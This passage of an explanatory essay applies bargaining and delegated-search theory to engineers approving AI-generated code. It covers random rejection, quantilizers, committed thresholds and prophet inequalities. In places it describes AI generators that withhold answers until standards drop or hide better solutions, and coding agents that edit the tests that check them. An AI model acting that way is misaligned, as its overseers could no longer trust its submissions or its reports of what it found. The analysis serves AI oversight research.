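In practice nobody knows the two counts. Fischer says he doesn't know how to choose *m* concretely, though he expects the gap between the counts to leave plenty of room. He suggests estimating the number of passing outputs from similar, easier problems with known solutions. The number of dangerous ones seems harder to estimate. If there were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the limit on the danger in the middle row would rise to 1 in 1,000. Lowering *m* after the generator returns nothing is risky, because the generator may be withholding answers until the standard drops.

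The counts must also include trivial variations. If every design comes in a trillion versions that differ only in their variable names, about 10,000 versions of each design, including the dangerous ones, will survive when *m* is 100 million. The approver can raise *m* to match, or she can prescribe the names and layout so that each design has only one version.

This makes the generator's task much harder, since only one in 100 million passing outputs now counts. Fischer thinks a smaller *m* might be enough for a generator of limited ability, because the dangerous outputs would only have to be too hard for it to find. He describes the method as a last resort and would prefer that nobody built a powerful system they couldn't trust.

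### Picking at random among acceptable outputs

If *m* is close to the number of passing outputs, only about one output survives, chosen at random. Fischer points out that this is nearly the same as a quantilizer, a decision rule that Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, explains that a quantilizer ranks possible actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top few percent. The actions come from a base distribution, which might be the things a person could do, weighted by how likely a person is to do them.

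Quantilization is safer than picking the best action because a quantilizer that uses the top fraction *q* never takes any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution would (Carey 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). The limit holds because the quantilizer discards everything outside that fraction and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1. If people would do something harmful once in a million tries, a quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent will do it at most once in 10,000. Taylor showed that its expected cost is likewise at most 100 times that of the base distribution. Choosing from the top 1 percent takes about 6.6 bits of selection, and each bit can at most double the chance of any given output. Here the bit count does limit the harm, because the approver has a base rate to multiply.

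The number of survivors matters much more for common features than for rare dangers. Suppose *n* outputs survive, their elaborateness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the generator picks the most elaborate. Its pick will have an average elaborateness of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.9999 with 10,000 survivors, 0.8 with four and 0.5 with one. Random rejection that leaves 10,000 outputs can remove every dangerous one and still leave the engineer with almost the most elaborate program possible. The proposer loses much of its power over this feature only when a handful are left. With a single survivor, proposer power averages 0.1 instead of 0.6, although a randomly chosen program still misses her ideal by 0.26 on average.

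A program picked at random from all those that pass a test may not be one anybody would want to use, because many of them are nothing like what a person would write. Fischer describes a weighted version of his rule that favours some outputs over others, but someone has to supply the weights. MIRI likewise cautions that quantilization depends strongly on the base distribution. It also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Risks add up even across unrelated tasks, since a 1 in 10,000 risk taken 10,000 times will probably cause harm at least once.

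Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each system a rough score in place of the real goal. In one task, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the real goal was to travel far and stay up. On all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the real measure than systems trained only to maximise the score. The strictest quantilizer, which used the top 1 percent, was clearly better at hopping than plain imitation of the human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee for quantilizers requires a limit on how much good the features missing from the score can do. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

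### If most passing outputs are unsafe

Picking at random protects the approver from a proposer's choice, but not from a bad set of options. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sometimes receives a false reward. If the agent picks at random among the situations with a high observed reward, its average loss is close to zero as long as false rewards are rare. Randomising helps because a reward-maximising agent would otherwise seek out the false rewards. According to the paper, it would achieve nothing if the false rewards were scattered at random.

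Gwern, a pseudonymous commenter on Fischer's post, objected that unsafe outputs are not rare. Making software secure takes deliberate work, and a single omission can undo it, so there are far more insecure ways to do most things than secure ones. If 90 percent of the trillion passing outputs were unsafe, setting *m* at 100 million would leave about 9,000 unsafe outputs among the 10,000 survivors. No value of *m* could remove the unsafe outputs and reliably leave any safe ones. Another commenter doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare for any task ambitious enough to change the course of history, since most ways of doing such a task would involve very dangerous technology.

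Gwern added that when flaws are common, even a little choice does a lot of damage. If half of all passing outputs have a certain flaw, a random pick will have it half the time. A generator that prefers the flaw will get it three times in four if it can choose between two random passing outputs, and almost always if it can choose among ten. Another commenter replied that the generator can only choose between the two outputs chance has supplied, so it can't settle every yes-or-no question as it likes. If the flaw occurs in one output in 1,000, at least one of the two will have it only about once in 500 cases.

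Fischer accepted that the method only suits goals that most acceptable outputs would achieve safely, but he considered this a limitation of every approach that relies on optimising less hard. He regarded ordinary security flaws as a separate and easier problem, because the defence is against accidents and human attackers, not a very capable system that picked the flaw on purpose. He thought preventing that kind of selection was extremely useful even if accidental flaws remained.

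The counting in his reply is sound, but the reply leaves common flaws for the tests to catch. Tests handle these well, because anyone who reads a few dozen passing outputs will notice a flaw that half of them share and can write a test for it. A flaw in one output in a billion will almost never appear in such a sample, but random rejection can remove it without anybody knowing what it looks like. Both methods can miss flaws of middling frequency. Someone who reads 50 outputs will miss a flaw that affects one in a hundred about three times in five. With *m* at 100 billion, only about ten of the trillion outputs would survive, and there would still be nearly a 1 in 10 chance that at least one had the flaw.

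## Announcing a stricter standard in advance

In the setter model, the approver waits for the proposal and accepts anything at least as good as the fallback. She can often do better by deciding and announcing in advance that she will refuse some proposals she would otherwise have accepted.

Suppose the approver in the running case announces that she will pass nothing above 0.4. The proposer, whose ideal is 1, prefers 0.4 to the fallback of 0, so it offers 0.4, and proposer power falls from 0.4 to zero. The same announcement works with a fallback of −0.2 or 0.3, because the proposer still prefers 0.4. A bad fallback therefore no longer helps the proposer, provided that the proposer can deliver 0.4 and believes the approver would reject 0.5 and take the fallback.

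### A rewrite, a repair and a patch

Suppose an AI system has found three ways to fix a fault in a sorting routine. A full rewrite is worth 10 to the engineer, a repair 6 and a quick patch 2. To the system, the rewrite is worth 1, the repair 5 and the patch 9. Rejection is worth 0 to both, and the engineer sees only the solution the system submits.

If she accepts anything above zero, the system submits the patch and she gets 2. If she announces a threshold of 5, the patch can't pass, so the system submits the repair and she gets 6. If she announces a threshold of 8, only the rewrite can pass, and she gets 10.

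The strictest threshold looks best only because she knows the rewrite exists. Suppose instead that each solution is possible half the time, independently of the others, and only the system knows which ones are possible.

| What the engineer accepts | Result if all three are possible | Average if each is possible half the time | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | 2 | 3.75 | 1 in 8 |
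| 5 or more | 6 | 5.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 8 or more | 10 | 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Her own pick, if she could see them all | 10 | 6.75 | 1 in 8 |

With a threshold of 5, she gets the repair half the time. In another quarter of cases only the rewrite is possible, so the system has to submit it. With a threshold of 8, she gets nothing half the time. The higher threshold is better for her only if each solution is possible more than 60 percent of the time.

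### When the patch arrives anyway

Suppose the engineer announces a threshold of 5 and the system submits the patch anyway. She gets 2 by accepting it and 0 by refusing, so keeping her word leaves her 2 worse off. A proposer that predicts she will give in will submit the patch every time, and she gains nothing from the announcement. She needs commitment, the ability to bind herself to the rule before she knows how much she will lose by following it.

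People find this hard, especially with a deadline the next day. Responders in the ultimatum game who turn down small shares do so out of resentment, which works as a crude commitment if the proposer expects it. An engineer who will face the same proposer many times has a calmer reason to refuse, since losing 2 today is worthwhile if it gets her 6 instead of 2 tomorrow.

The rule is easier to keep when software enforces it, because a program has no deadline to meet. A company can put the threshold into a check that runs before any code joins the main version. But the commitment holds only if the engineer cannot switch the check off and the AI system cannot edit it. The second condition matters in practice because the coding agents in *Merged, Not Measured* often changed tests as well as code.

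The rule also helps only if the proposer responds to it. A system that tests its drafts against the check before submitting one will skip the patch and submit the repair. But if a system writes a single draft without regard to the check, it will submit the same draft as before, and the threshold will only lower the value of some results from 2 to 0.

### Delegated search

Economists have studied such rules since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström wrote a doctoral thesis on how much choice to leave to a better-informed agent. He concluded that an agent should have more discretion the closer its preferences are to those of the person it acts for, according to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025). Hajiaghayi and Shin credit Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), with the first version of the problem in which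 the agent picks from a set of separate projects.

In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the approver can check only the project that the agent proposes, and she decides in advance which combinations of benefit to herself and benefit to the agent she will allow. They worked out the best rule under particular assumptions about payoffs. The approver may also give some weight to the agent's benefit. If the engineer cared about the system's scores as much as her own, the rewrite, the repair and the patch would each be worth 11 to her, and any threshold would only raise the chance of getting nothing.

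Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, used nearly the same model to study how much the approver loses by delegating. In one of their examples, companies search for ways to structure a merger that a regulator must approve. The proposer draws *n* candidate solutions at random from a distribution that the approver knows. Each candidate has one value for the approver and another for the proposer, and the two may be related in any way. The approver announces which solutions are eligible, the proposer submits one, and the approver checks its value to her. She never sees the others. Kleinberg and Kleinberg compare her result with the average value to her of the best of the *n* candidates, which she could have had by searching herself.

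She can't improve on this arrangement with a more elaborate procedure, such as asking for a list of options and a report on each. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she could get the same results as any procedure she commits to by declaring eligible exactly the solutions it might have ended with, and then taking a single proposal.

Their main result is that the approver can always secure at least half of the benchmark on average by setting a single threshold on her own value, however badly the proposer's interests conflict with hers. She can set this threshold without knowing what the proposer wants.

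### The gambler and the prophet

The proof relies on prophet inequalities, which are results in probability theory. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time. She knows the odds for each in advance, but when a prize appears she must either take it and stop or let it go for good. A prophet who can foresee every prize takes the best one. A prophet inequality sets a minimum for the gambler's average winnings as a share of the prophet's. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn proved that the gambler can average at least half as much as the prophet by fixing one threshold and taking the first prize that reaches it.

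Lining up the proposer's candidates from most to least preferred connects the two problems. The proposer submits the first candidate in the line that passes the threshold, because that is its favourite among those that pass. A gambler who walked along the line with the same threshold would stop at the same candidate. The approver therefore gets what the gambler gets, even though she never sees the line, and the proposer's preferences only set the order in which the prizes appear.

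*Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) sketches a short way to choose the threshold, *t*. A candidate's excess is the amount by which its value exceeds *t*, or zero if it falls short. The method chooses *t* so that the candidates' average excesses add up to *t* itself. For the rewrite, the repair and the patch, *t* is 4. The rewrite would exceed it by 6 and the repair by 2, but each is possible only half the time, so their average excesses are 3 and 1.

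The best candidate is never worth more than *t* plus the sum of all the excesses, so its average value is at most 2*t*. It remains to show that the engineer averages at least *t*. Let *P* be the chance that some candidate passes. Whenever one does, she gets at least *t*, which contributes at least *P* × *t* to her average. She also gets a candidate's whole excess whenever it is the only one that passes, because the system then has nothing else to submit. The chance that no other candidate passes is at least 1 − *P*, whatever the candidate's own value, because the candidates are independent. On average, she therefore also collects at least 1 − *P* of the total excess, or (1 − *P*) × *t*. The two parts add up to *t*, which is at least half the best candidate's average value.

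In the example *P* is three quarters, so the engineer is guaranteed an average of at least 3 + 1 = 4. Her actual average is 5.5, because the argument leaves out some of her gains. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's proof is similar but sets the threshold to give an even chance that something passes.

In general, no rule can guarantee the engineer more than half of what she would average by choosing for herself. Suppose a patch worth 1 is always possible, a rewrite worth 100 is possible once in a hundred cases, and the system always prefers the patch. If she allows the patch, she gets 1. If she forbids it, she gets 100 once in a hundred cases, which also averages 1. If she could choose for herself, she would average 1.99.

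Kleinberg and Kleinberg obtain better guarantees under more favorable conditions. If how much the proposer likes a solution is unrelated to its value for the approver, and values vary smoothly, a threshold secures 1 − 1/*e* of the benchmark, or about 63 percent. If the approver can also see how much the proposer gains, the share rises to nearly 74.5 percent when there are many candidates. To get this, she sets a higher threshold for solutions the proposer likes more, just as a gambler should be choosier about early prizes than late ones. New York's 60 percent rule for large levy increases works similarly.

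### Setting the bar

These guarantees are for the worst case, and a threshold can do much better in ordinary cases. Suppose the quality of an AI system's drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to which draft the system ranks highest. If the engineer accepts any draft, the quality of what she gets averages 0.5, however many drafts the system writes.

| Drafts the system writes | Best threshold | Average quality with that threshold | Average quality of the best draft |
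|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The right threshold depends heavily on how many drafts the system writes. If it writes only one, any threshold does harm. If it writes ten, a threshold suited to 100 would reject all of them about 60 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how much effort the proposer has put in matters more than knowing how much it gains from its proposal.

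In another version of the model, both parties know the possible solutions and the chance that each will work, but the proposer must spend effort, measured in the same units as value, to find out whether one does. The threshold then applies to a solution's value minus the ratio of that effort to its chance of working. A rewrite worth 10 that works half the time and takes 1 unit of effort to investigate counts as 8. The approver again secures at least half of what she could get by searching herself, after subtracting effort.

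An approver also has to know how likely solutions of different values are. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with one proposer, no rule chosen without that knowledge can guarantee any fixed share of the benchmark. If she demands at least 5 and every solution is worth 4, she gets nothing. If she accepts anything, she may get a solution worth almost nothing when an excellent one was available.

She must also be able to check values. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) on approvers who can only permit or forbid whole kinds of action, without seeing what a particular action is worth. Such an approver is not guaranteed any fixed share of the benchmark. Even finding the best list of permitted actions is computationally hard, although a simple method achieves at least a third of what that list would. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment*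 (2025) improves on this with a reasonably fast algorithm that comes as close as one likes to the best list. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) covers the intermediate case, where the approver can check a value but must use resources to do so. The proposer may then exaggerate if it thinks a check is unlikely, and the approver again has no guaranteed share of the benchmark. An engineer who can test programs quickly is therefore much better placed to use a threshold than one who would need a week to judge a program.

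### Proposals with several parts

AI systems often propose several changes at once, and setting a minimum value for each change may then protect the approver poorly. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, the approver can accept up to two of three items. Two items are safe, and each is worth 1 to her and 2 to the proposer. The third, risky item is worth 12 to her a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, and it is worth only 1 to the proposer. If she accepts any two items, the proposer submits both safe ones and she gets 2. If she announces that she will accept at most one safe item, the proposer adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12 to her, and her average rises to 4. She would average 4.75 if she chose the items herself.

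They prove that rules of this type, which reserve room for certain kinds of item and set a threshold for each kind, again guarantee half of the benchmark. The proof covers limits called matroids, such as "any two items" or "at most one of each kind". For less regular limits, such as a fixed budget shared by large and small items, *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of just over 41 percent, up from a previous best of about 11 percent, and shows that no rule can guarantee more than about 48 percent. A single threshold on the total value of the package guarantees 30 percent.

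### Offers that expire

The proposer in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model can look at every candidate before choosing. A system that writes programs can do this because its old drafts remain available, but one that books flights or bids for advertising space may have to accept an offer before it sees the next. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) shows that the approver can lose far more when offers arrive this way, because the proposer gains by waiting.

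They give an example with two rounds. In round one, the proposer always gets 3, while the approver gets 8 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. In round two, the approver always gets 4, while the proposer gets 16 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. An approver who searched for herself would take the 8 if it came and otherwise wait for the 4, for an average of 5.

Suppose she delegates and will accept the option that gives the proposer 16. A one in four chance of 16 is worth 4 to the proposer, more than the 3 it can get now. It therefore always waits, and she averages at most 4. Her best rule is to accept the 8 in round one and, in round two, only the option that gives the proposer 2. She then averages 4.25. She has to reject offers worth 4 to her so that the proposer has no reason to wait for them.

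With more rounds, the loss can be severe. In Braun and colleagues' worst case there are *n* rounds, and each produces an option worth 1 to the approver with probability 1/*n* and a worthless one otherwise. If she searched herself, she would succeed at least 63 percent of the time. But the proposer's payoff has *n* possible levels, each *n*<sup>4</sup> times the one below, so the proposer will wait for even a slim chance of reaching the next level. The approver can prevent this only by refusing most of the good options, which reduces her chance of success to the order of 1/*n*. With 100 rounds and a plain yes-or-no rule, she succeeds at most about 2 percent of the time.

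She can always secure 1/*n* by accepting anything in the most promising round and nothing in the others. If the proposer may submit up to *k* options, she can raise her guaranteed share to the order of *k*/*n* by picking the best run of *k* consecutive rounds and ending the search if the proposer skips any of them. The gain is the same if the proposer can instead see *k* rounds ahead.

Few real proposers have payoffs that differ so much. When the largest payoff is at most α times the smallest, Braun and colleagues find a rule whose guaranteed share doesn't depend on the number of rounds and shrinks slowly as α grows, roughly as log log α / log α. If the approver knows nothing about the proposer's payoffs except α, the guaranteed share falls much faster, in proportion to 1/α. So when offers expire, the approver benefits from knowing what the proposer wants, which Kleinberg and Kleinberg's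 approver didn't need to know.

### Learning where to set the threshold

An engineer who gives an AI system hundreds of similar tasks can find a good threshold by trial and error. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024) studies an approver who starts without knowing what the proposer can offer. It measures her regret, the total amount by which she falls short of someone who used the best rule from the start.

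In the simplest case, the same solutions are available every round and the proposer thinks only about the current round. Suppose the rewrite, the repair and the patch are always possible. The engineer first accepts anything and gets the patch. She then asks for more than 2 and gets the repair, then asks for more than 6 and gets the rewrite. When she asks for more than 10 she gets nothing, so from then on she asks for 10 and gets the rewrite. Compared with getting the rewrite every time, she loses 8, 4, 0 and 10 in the first four rounds, a total of 22, and loses nothing more however many rounds follow.

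Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that her regret in this case grows no faster than the number of solutions. With a quicker search, it grows no faster than log log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, which barely increases as *T* grows. If the solutions vary at random from round to round, her regret can grow roughly as the square root of *T*, so her average regret per round still shrinks towards zero.

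A patient proposer can defeat this. The system gets 9 from the patch and only 1 from the rewrite, so it can submit the patch when the threshold allows it and nothing when the threshold is higher. The engineer then sees exactly what she would see if the patch were all it had. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no rule solves this problem for her. Suppose one solution is worth 1/2 to the approver and 1 to the proposer, and the proposer may also have a second that is worth 1 to the approver and very little to itself. A rule that does well when only the first exists must accept it in at least two thirds of a long series of rounds, so a proposer that has both can hide the second and get at least two thirds of the maximum. If it revealed the second, a rule that did well in that case would accept the second at least two thirds of the time, leaving the proposer with little more than one third.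 The proposer does better by hiding the second solution as long as that solution is worth less than 1/2 to it, so no rule does well in both cases.

A proposer may even hide a solution that is better for both sides if it fears that showing it would raise the standard for later rounds.

The approver can recover if the proposer cares less about the future than the present. She does so by delaying her reaction, so that what the proposer reveals today affects the threshold only some rounds later. If the proposer values each round at 90 percent of the one before, a delay of about 46 rounds ensures that hiding a solution never gains it more than a tenth of the largest payoff available in a round. The delay must be longer when the better solution is worth less to the proposer, because the proposer then gives up less by hiding it. If that solution is worth almost nothing to the proposer (less than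 *e*<sup>−*T*</sup> over *T* rounds), learning fails whatever method she uses.

An AI system is close to the short-sighted proposer if it keeps no record of earlier tasks and its developer doesn't train it on their results. It may not be if it remembers what passed before, or if its developer trains it over many rounds against the same check. The approver can't tell which kind of system it faces from the submissions alone, because a proposer that hides its better solutions looks just like one that has none.

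### Value the threshold does not measure

All these guarantees concern only the value that the approver checks. Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that she cares about nothing else, but a software test rarely measures everything its user cares about. Suppose the rewrite scores 10 on the engineer's test but also deletes the log of past changes, which the test doesn't measure and which is worth 7 to her. The rewrite is then worth 3 to her. A threshold of 5 still gets her the repair, worth 6, but raising the threshold to 8 gets her the rewrite, which is worth half as much.

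A threshold also cannot reward a proposal for exceeding it. With a threshold of 5, the system gains nothing by submitting a good rewrite instead of the repair, so it submits the repair. Kleinberg and Kleinberg mention research on approvers who can make some proposals harder to submit without forbidding them, for instance by requiring longer justifications. An engineer could ask for a written justification of every package a program adds, but that too affects only the features she thinks to ask about.

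## Trying again after a rejection

An engineer who cannot commit to an acceptance threshold can still reject a tolerable program and wait for the next one. New Lebanon's voters did something similar in 2025, and the next request was smaller. Whether repeated rejections lead a proposer to make concessions depends largely on how much the proposer knows about the approver.

If the proposer knows that her ideal is 0.4, refusing gains her nothing. Suppose both parties would rather settle sooner than later, and take the best deal she could ever get by waiting. Because that deal is at least one round away, she would accept a slightly worse one today. The proposer therefore never has to offer the better deal, and the same reasoning applies to the slightly worse one, and so on down to a deal that is no better for her than the fallback. So the proposer offers 0.8 in every round and she might as well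 accept the first time. Ali and colleagues credit the political scientist David Primo (2002) with showing that this case has only one equilibrium outcome. (In an equilibrium, neither party could do better by changing its own plan.)

### A proposer who doesn't know what will pass

Oregon's school boards often lost their first vote because they were unsure what voters would accept. Suppose the approver's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the fallback is 0, and the proposer's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 1. An offer passes if the approver's ideal is at least half the offer. An offer of 1 passes half the time, and the proposer's average loss is 0.5. An offer of 0.5 passes three quarters of the time, with an average loss of 0.44. The best single offer is two thirds, with an average loss of 0.41, and the approver still vetoes it a third of the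 time. The proposer could avoid most vetoes by asking for less, but it would give up too much when its offer passed.

The proposer can do better by offering a menu of several options at once. If the proposer lets the approver pick any point from 0 to 1, she picks her own ideal and never vetoes, and the proposer's average loss falls to 0.33.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, call this full delegation. They prove that whenever higher ideals between 0 and 1 are no more likely than lower ones, it is the best of all the procedures the proposer could commit to, including several rounds of offers or talks and menus that contain lotteries. The approver gets exactly what she wants because only she knows her ideal, even though the proposer writes the menu and is the only one who can commit.

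In other cases the proposer offers less choice. If higher ideals are more likely than lower ones and the proposer cares only about the average outcome, it does best to offer 1 alone. Between these extremes, the best menu often runs from some minimum up to 1. The minimum falls as the proposer becomes more averse to risk, because a longer menu makes a veto less likely. It rises when the approver is more likely to share the proposer's views, so a friendlier approver gets less choice, because the proposer offers choice only to avoid a veto. Holmström's approver, by contrast, gave more freedom to an agent who agreed with her, because she wanted to use what the agent knew.

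Salespeople offer menus when they show a customer a few products, and legislatures do so when they authorise spending up to a ceiling. An AI system that returns three versions of a sorting routine also offers a menu, although its developer may not have had vetoes in mind.

### The patient buyer

Most proposers can't commit to a menu or a final offer. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist who can't commit may lose all its power, a claim now known as the Coase conjecture.

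Suppose a seller has a machine that costs nothing to make and lasts forever. The buyer values it at either 10 or 6, with a 75 percent chance of 10. A seller who could commit to one price would ask 10 and earn 7.5 on average. Without commitment, a refusal at 10 suggests that the buyer values the machine at 6, and the seller then wants to cut the price to 6. A buyer who values it at 10 can foresee this and wait. If a payoff is worth 1 percent less with each round of delay, she won't pay more than 6.04 now when she expects a price of 6 in the next round. The seller ends up charging about 6 whichever value the buyer has.

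*The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022) explains that the seller competes with its own future offers. In the 1980s, economists proved versions of the Coase conjecture for bargaining over a price. If it also held for bargaining over a policy, a patient approver could undo much of the proposer's power just by refusing.

### Making the less sympathetic approver an offer first

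Buyers always prefer lower prices, but an approver with an ideal point doesn't always prefer offers closer to the fallback. Ali and colleagues use this difference to find a way around the conjecture, and they explain their method with an example of two possible approvers.

Suppose the approver's ideal is either 0.4, as in the running case, or 0.7. The proposer thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it is 0.7. The proposer's payoff is the outcome, which ranges from 0 to 1. The approver's gain is how much closer the outcome is to her ideal than the fallback of 0 is.

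If the proposer knew which approver it faced, it would offer 0.8 to the one at 0.4 and 1 to the one at 0.7, who prefers 1 to the fallback, for an average payoff of 0.95. If it doesn't know, it can't achieve this by offering a menu of 0.8 and 1, because the approver at 0.7 would also choose 0.8, which is only 0.1 from her ideal.

A menu of 0.4 and 1 works better. The approver at 0.4 picks 0.4. The approver at 0.7 is 0.3 away from both options and picks 1 in equilibrium. (The proposer could make her strictly prefer 1 by lowering the other option a little.) The average payoff is 0.85. The menu leaves out 0.7, which she would have liked best, so a choice of options doesn't necessarily include a good one.

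Suppose the proposer can make only one offer at a time and can't commit to later ones. If it starts high and comes down after each refusal, the Coase argument applies. The approver at 0.7 knows an offer of 0.8 will follow, and she prefers 0.8 to 1. If each round is worth 99 percent of the one before, she rejects anything above 0.806. When both parties are patient, a proposer whose offers only come down averages no more than about 0.8.

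The proposer can instead start by offering slightly less than 0.4. The approver at 0.4 accepts, because this is almost exactly what she wants. The approver at 0.7 refuses, because she expects the next offer to be 1, and waiting for it is as good for her as accepting now. After a refusal, the proposer knows it faces the approver at 0.7, so it offers 1 and has no reason to lower the offer if she refuses again. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. If each round is worth 99 percent of the one before, the first offer is 0.396 and the proposer's average payoff is 0.84, which approaches 0.85 as the parties become more patient.

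| Situation | Outcome if her ideal is 0.4 | Outcome if her ideal is 0.7 | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer knows her ideal | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Menu of 0.4 and 1, or 0.4 first and then 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Proposer comes down to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Wearing the proposer down by rejecting offers doesn't help the approver at 0.4, who ends up at 0.8, as she would with a single vote. It does help the approver at 0.7, because the proposer might mistake her for someone harder to please, and she ends up 0.1 from her ideal instead of 0.3. When the proposer leapfrogs, the approver at 0.4 gets exactly what she wants, and the approver at 0.7 does no better than she would if the proposer knew her ideal.

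The table also shows that a second chance need not hurt the proposer. The best single offer in this example is 0.8, which both approvers accept, so even a worn-down proposer does as well as one with a single attempt. But if the chance of facing the approver at 0.7 is 90 percent, a second chance hurts a proposer who comes down. A single offer of 1 would then average 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for coming down and about 0.94 for leapfrogging.

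The kind of equilibrium Ali and colleagues construct depends on how likely the higher ideal is. In this example, the proposer comes down to 0.8 if that chance is below about two thirds, and leapfrogs at once if it is between two thirds and about 81 percent. Above that, it first proposes 1, which an approver with an ideal of 0.7 sometimes accepts. If 1 is rejected, it picks at random between leapfrogging and coming down. Ali and colleagues don't establish whether the example has other equilibria that are worse for the proposer, so the last row of the table is a limit on what a proposer gets by coming down, not a proven alternative when the chance is 75 percent.

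A proposer with full commitment could do slightly better still by insisting on 1 for about 40 rounds and then offering 0.8. The wait is just long enough that the approver at 0.7 would rather accept 1 immediately, while the approver at 0.4 waits for 0.8. The proposer then averages about 0.88. Without commitment, the threat to wait isn't credible, because once the approver has refused 1, the proposer knows that her ideal is 0.4 and wants to offer 0.8 straight away.

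### Two outcomes from the same rules

It is hard to tell what else could happen with only two possible approvers, so Ali and colleagues also study a model in which the approver's ideal can lie anywhere in a range. In that model, both kinds of equilibrium can exist under the same rules and preferences.

Suppose ideals range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 the most likely and the likelihood falling evenly to zero at each end. The proofs need every ideal in the range to have some minimum likelihood, which a tiny change to this distribution would provide. The proposer's payoff is again the outcome. The best single offer is about 0.82, which passes two thirds of the time, for an average payoff of 0.54.

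If the parties are very patient and the proposer comes down in small steps, each approver can wait until the offer is close to her ideal. The average payoff is then 0.50, and the proposer has almost no power, so being able to try again has hurt the proposer. This is roughly what one would expect from the Coase conjecture.

In the other equilibrium, the proposer does about as well as it would with full commitment. Its best menu runs from 0.77 to 1, with an average payoff of 0.55. Without a menu, it gets this result by first offering the fallback, which approvers with ideals below 0.39 accept. It then starts near 1 and comes down in small steps to 0.77. It can stop there because the approvers who would have held out for less have already accepted the fallback.

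The approver in the running case, whose ideal is 0.4, would get 0.4 in the first equilibrium and 0.77 in the second. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to norms, the shared expectations about how the parties will bargain. In the second equilibrium, the proposer keeps to its plan partly because, if it departed, the approver would expect the first kind of bargaining. They suggest laboratory experiments to find out which norm people follow.

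Their result also holds for a committee that decides by majority vote, as long as the members know each other's ideals and the proposer learns only whether an offer passed. The result assumes that the matter is closed once an offer passes. If an accepted offer became the fallback for the next one, approvers would have other reasons to be careful.

Concessions after a veto, such as New Lebanon's, look like the first kind of bargaining. When President Obama vetoed a bill in 2016, he promised to sign it if Congress returned it having "appropriately addressed these concerns". Ali and colleagues caution that later offers will not always be concessions. A proposer that leapfrogs asks for more after a refusal, which an observer expecting concessions might mistake for stubbornness.

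### A last chance and a larger majority

Earlier studies mostly gave the proposer only a few attempts or, like Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 model, assumed that voters did not think ahead. Suppose the approvers at 0.4 and 0.7 vote for anything better than the fallback without considering later offers. The proposer first offers 1, which the approver at 0.7 accepts. If that offer is rejected, the proposer offers 0.8, which the approver at 0.4 accepts. The average payoff is 0.95, the same as with full information, so repeated votes help a proposer a great deal if voters are short-sighted.

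The political scientist Charles Cameron analysed a two-round version in his 2000 book on presidential vetoes, *Veto Bargaining*. The two-round limit gives the proposer some power to commit, because the approver can't get a better offer by rejecting the second one.

In Evdokimov's model, the proposer has two attempts and the voters do think ahead. The proposer always wants a larger outcome, and the voters' ideals depend on circumstances that only they know. Suppose one voter's consent is enough, and her ideal is 0.3 with a 60 percent chance and 0.7 otherwise. The best single offer is 0.6, which passes either way. With two attempts, the proposer can start at 0.8 and fall back to 0.6. A voter at 0.7 accepts 0.8 because 0.6 is just as far from her ideal. The average outcome rises to 0.68, and the voter is no worse off in either case than with the single offer.

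Requiring more votes can also help the proposer. A larger majority may include someone who wants less, so the second offer has to be lower. Suppose it falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the voters needed to pass the first offer still prefer 0.7, they will now accept anything up to 1 to avoid 0.4. Whether the proposer gains overall depends on how often the first offer passes and which of several possible equilibria occurs.

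Evdokimov suggests that school budgets might therefore be larger in New York, which allows a second vote, than in New Jersey, where a contingency plan follows the first defeat. He doesn't test this prediction. He reports that each year from 2015 to 2019, New York voters rejected 0.7 to 2.4 percent of first budgets and 16.7 to 33.3 percent of revised ones. Most revised budgets passed, but the second vote was much riskier for the boards than the first.

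### A test doesn't wait for a better offer

Like the short-sighted voter, a verifier passes anything that meets its standard, even if a better output would have come next. If the standard is set at what the engineer would put up with, 0.8, a system that tends towards 1 will get 0.8 accepted. She can get 0.4 by setting the standard there in advance.

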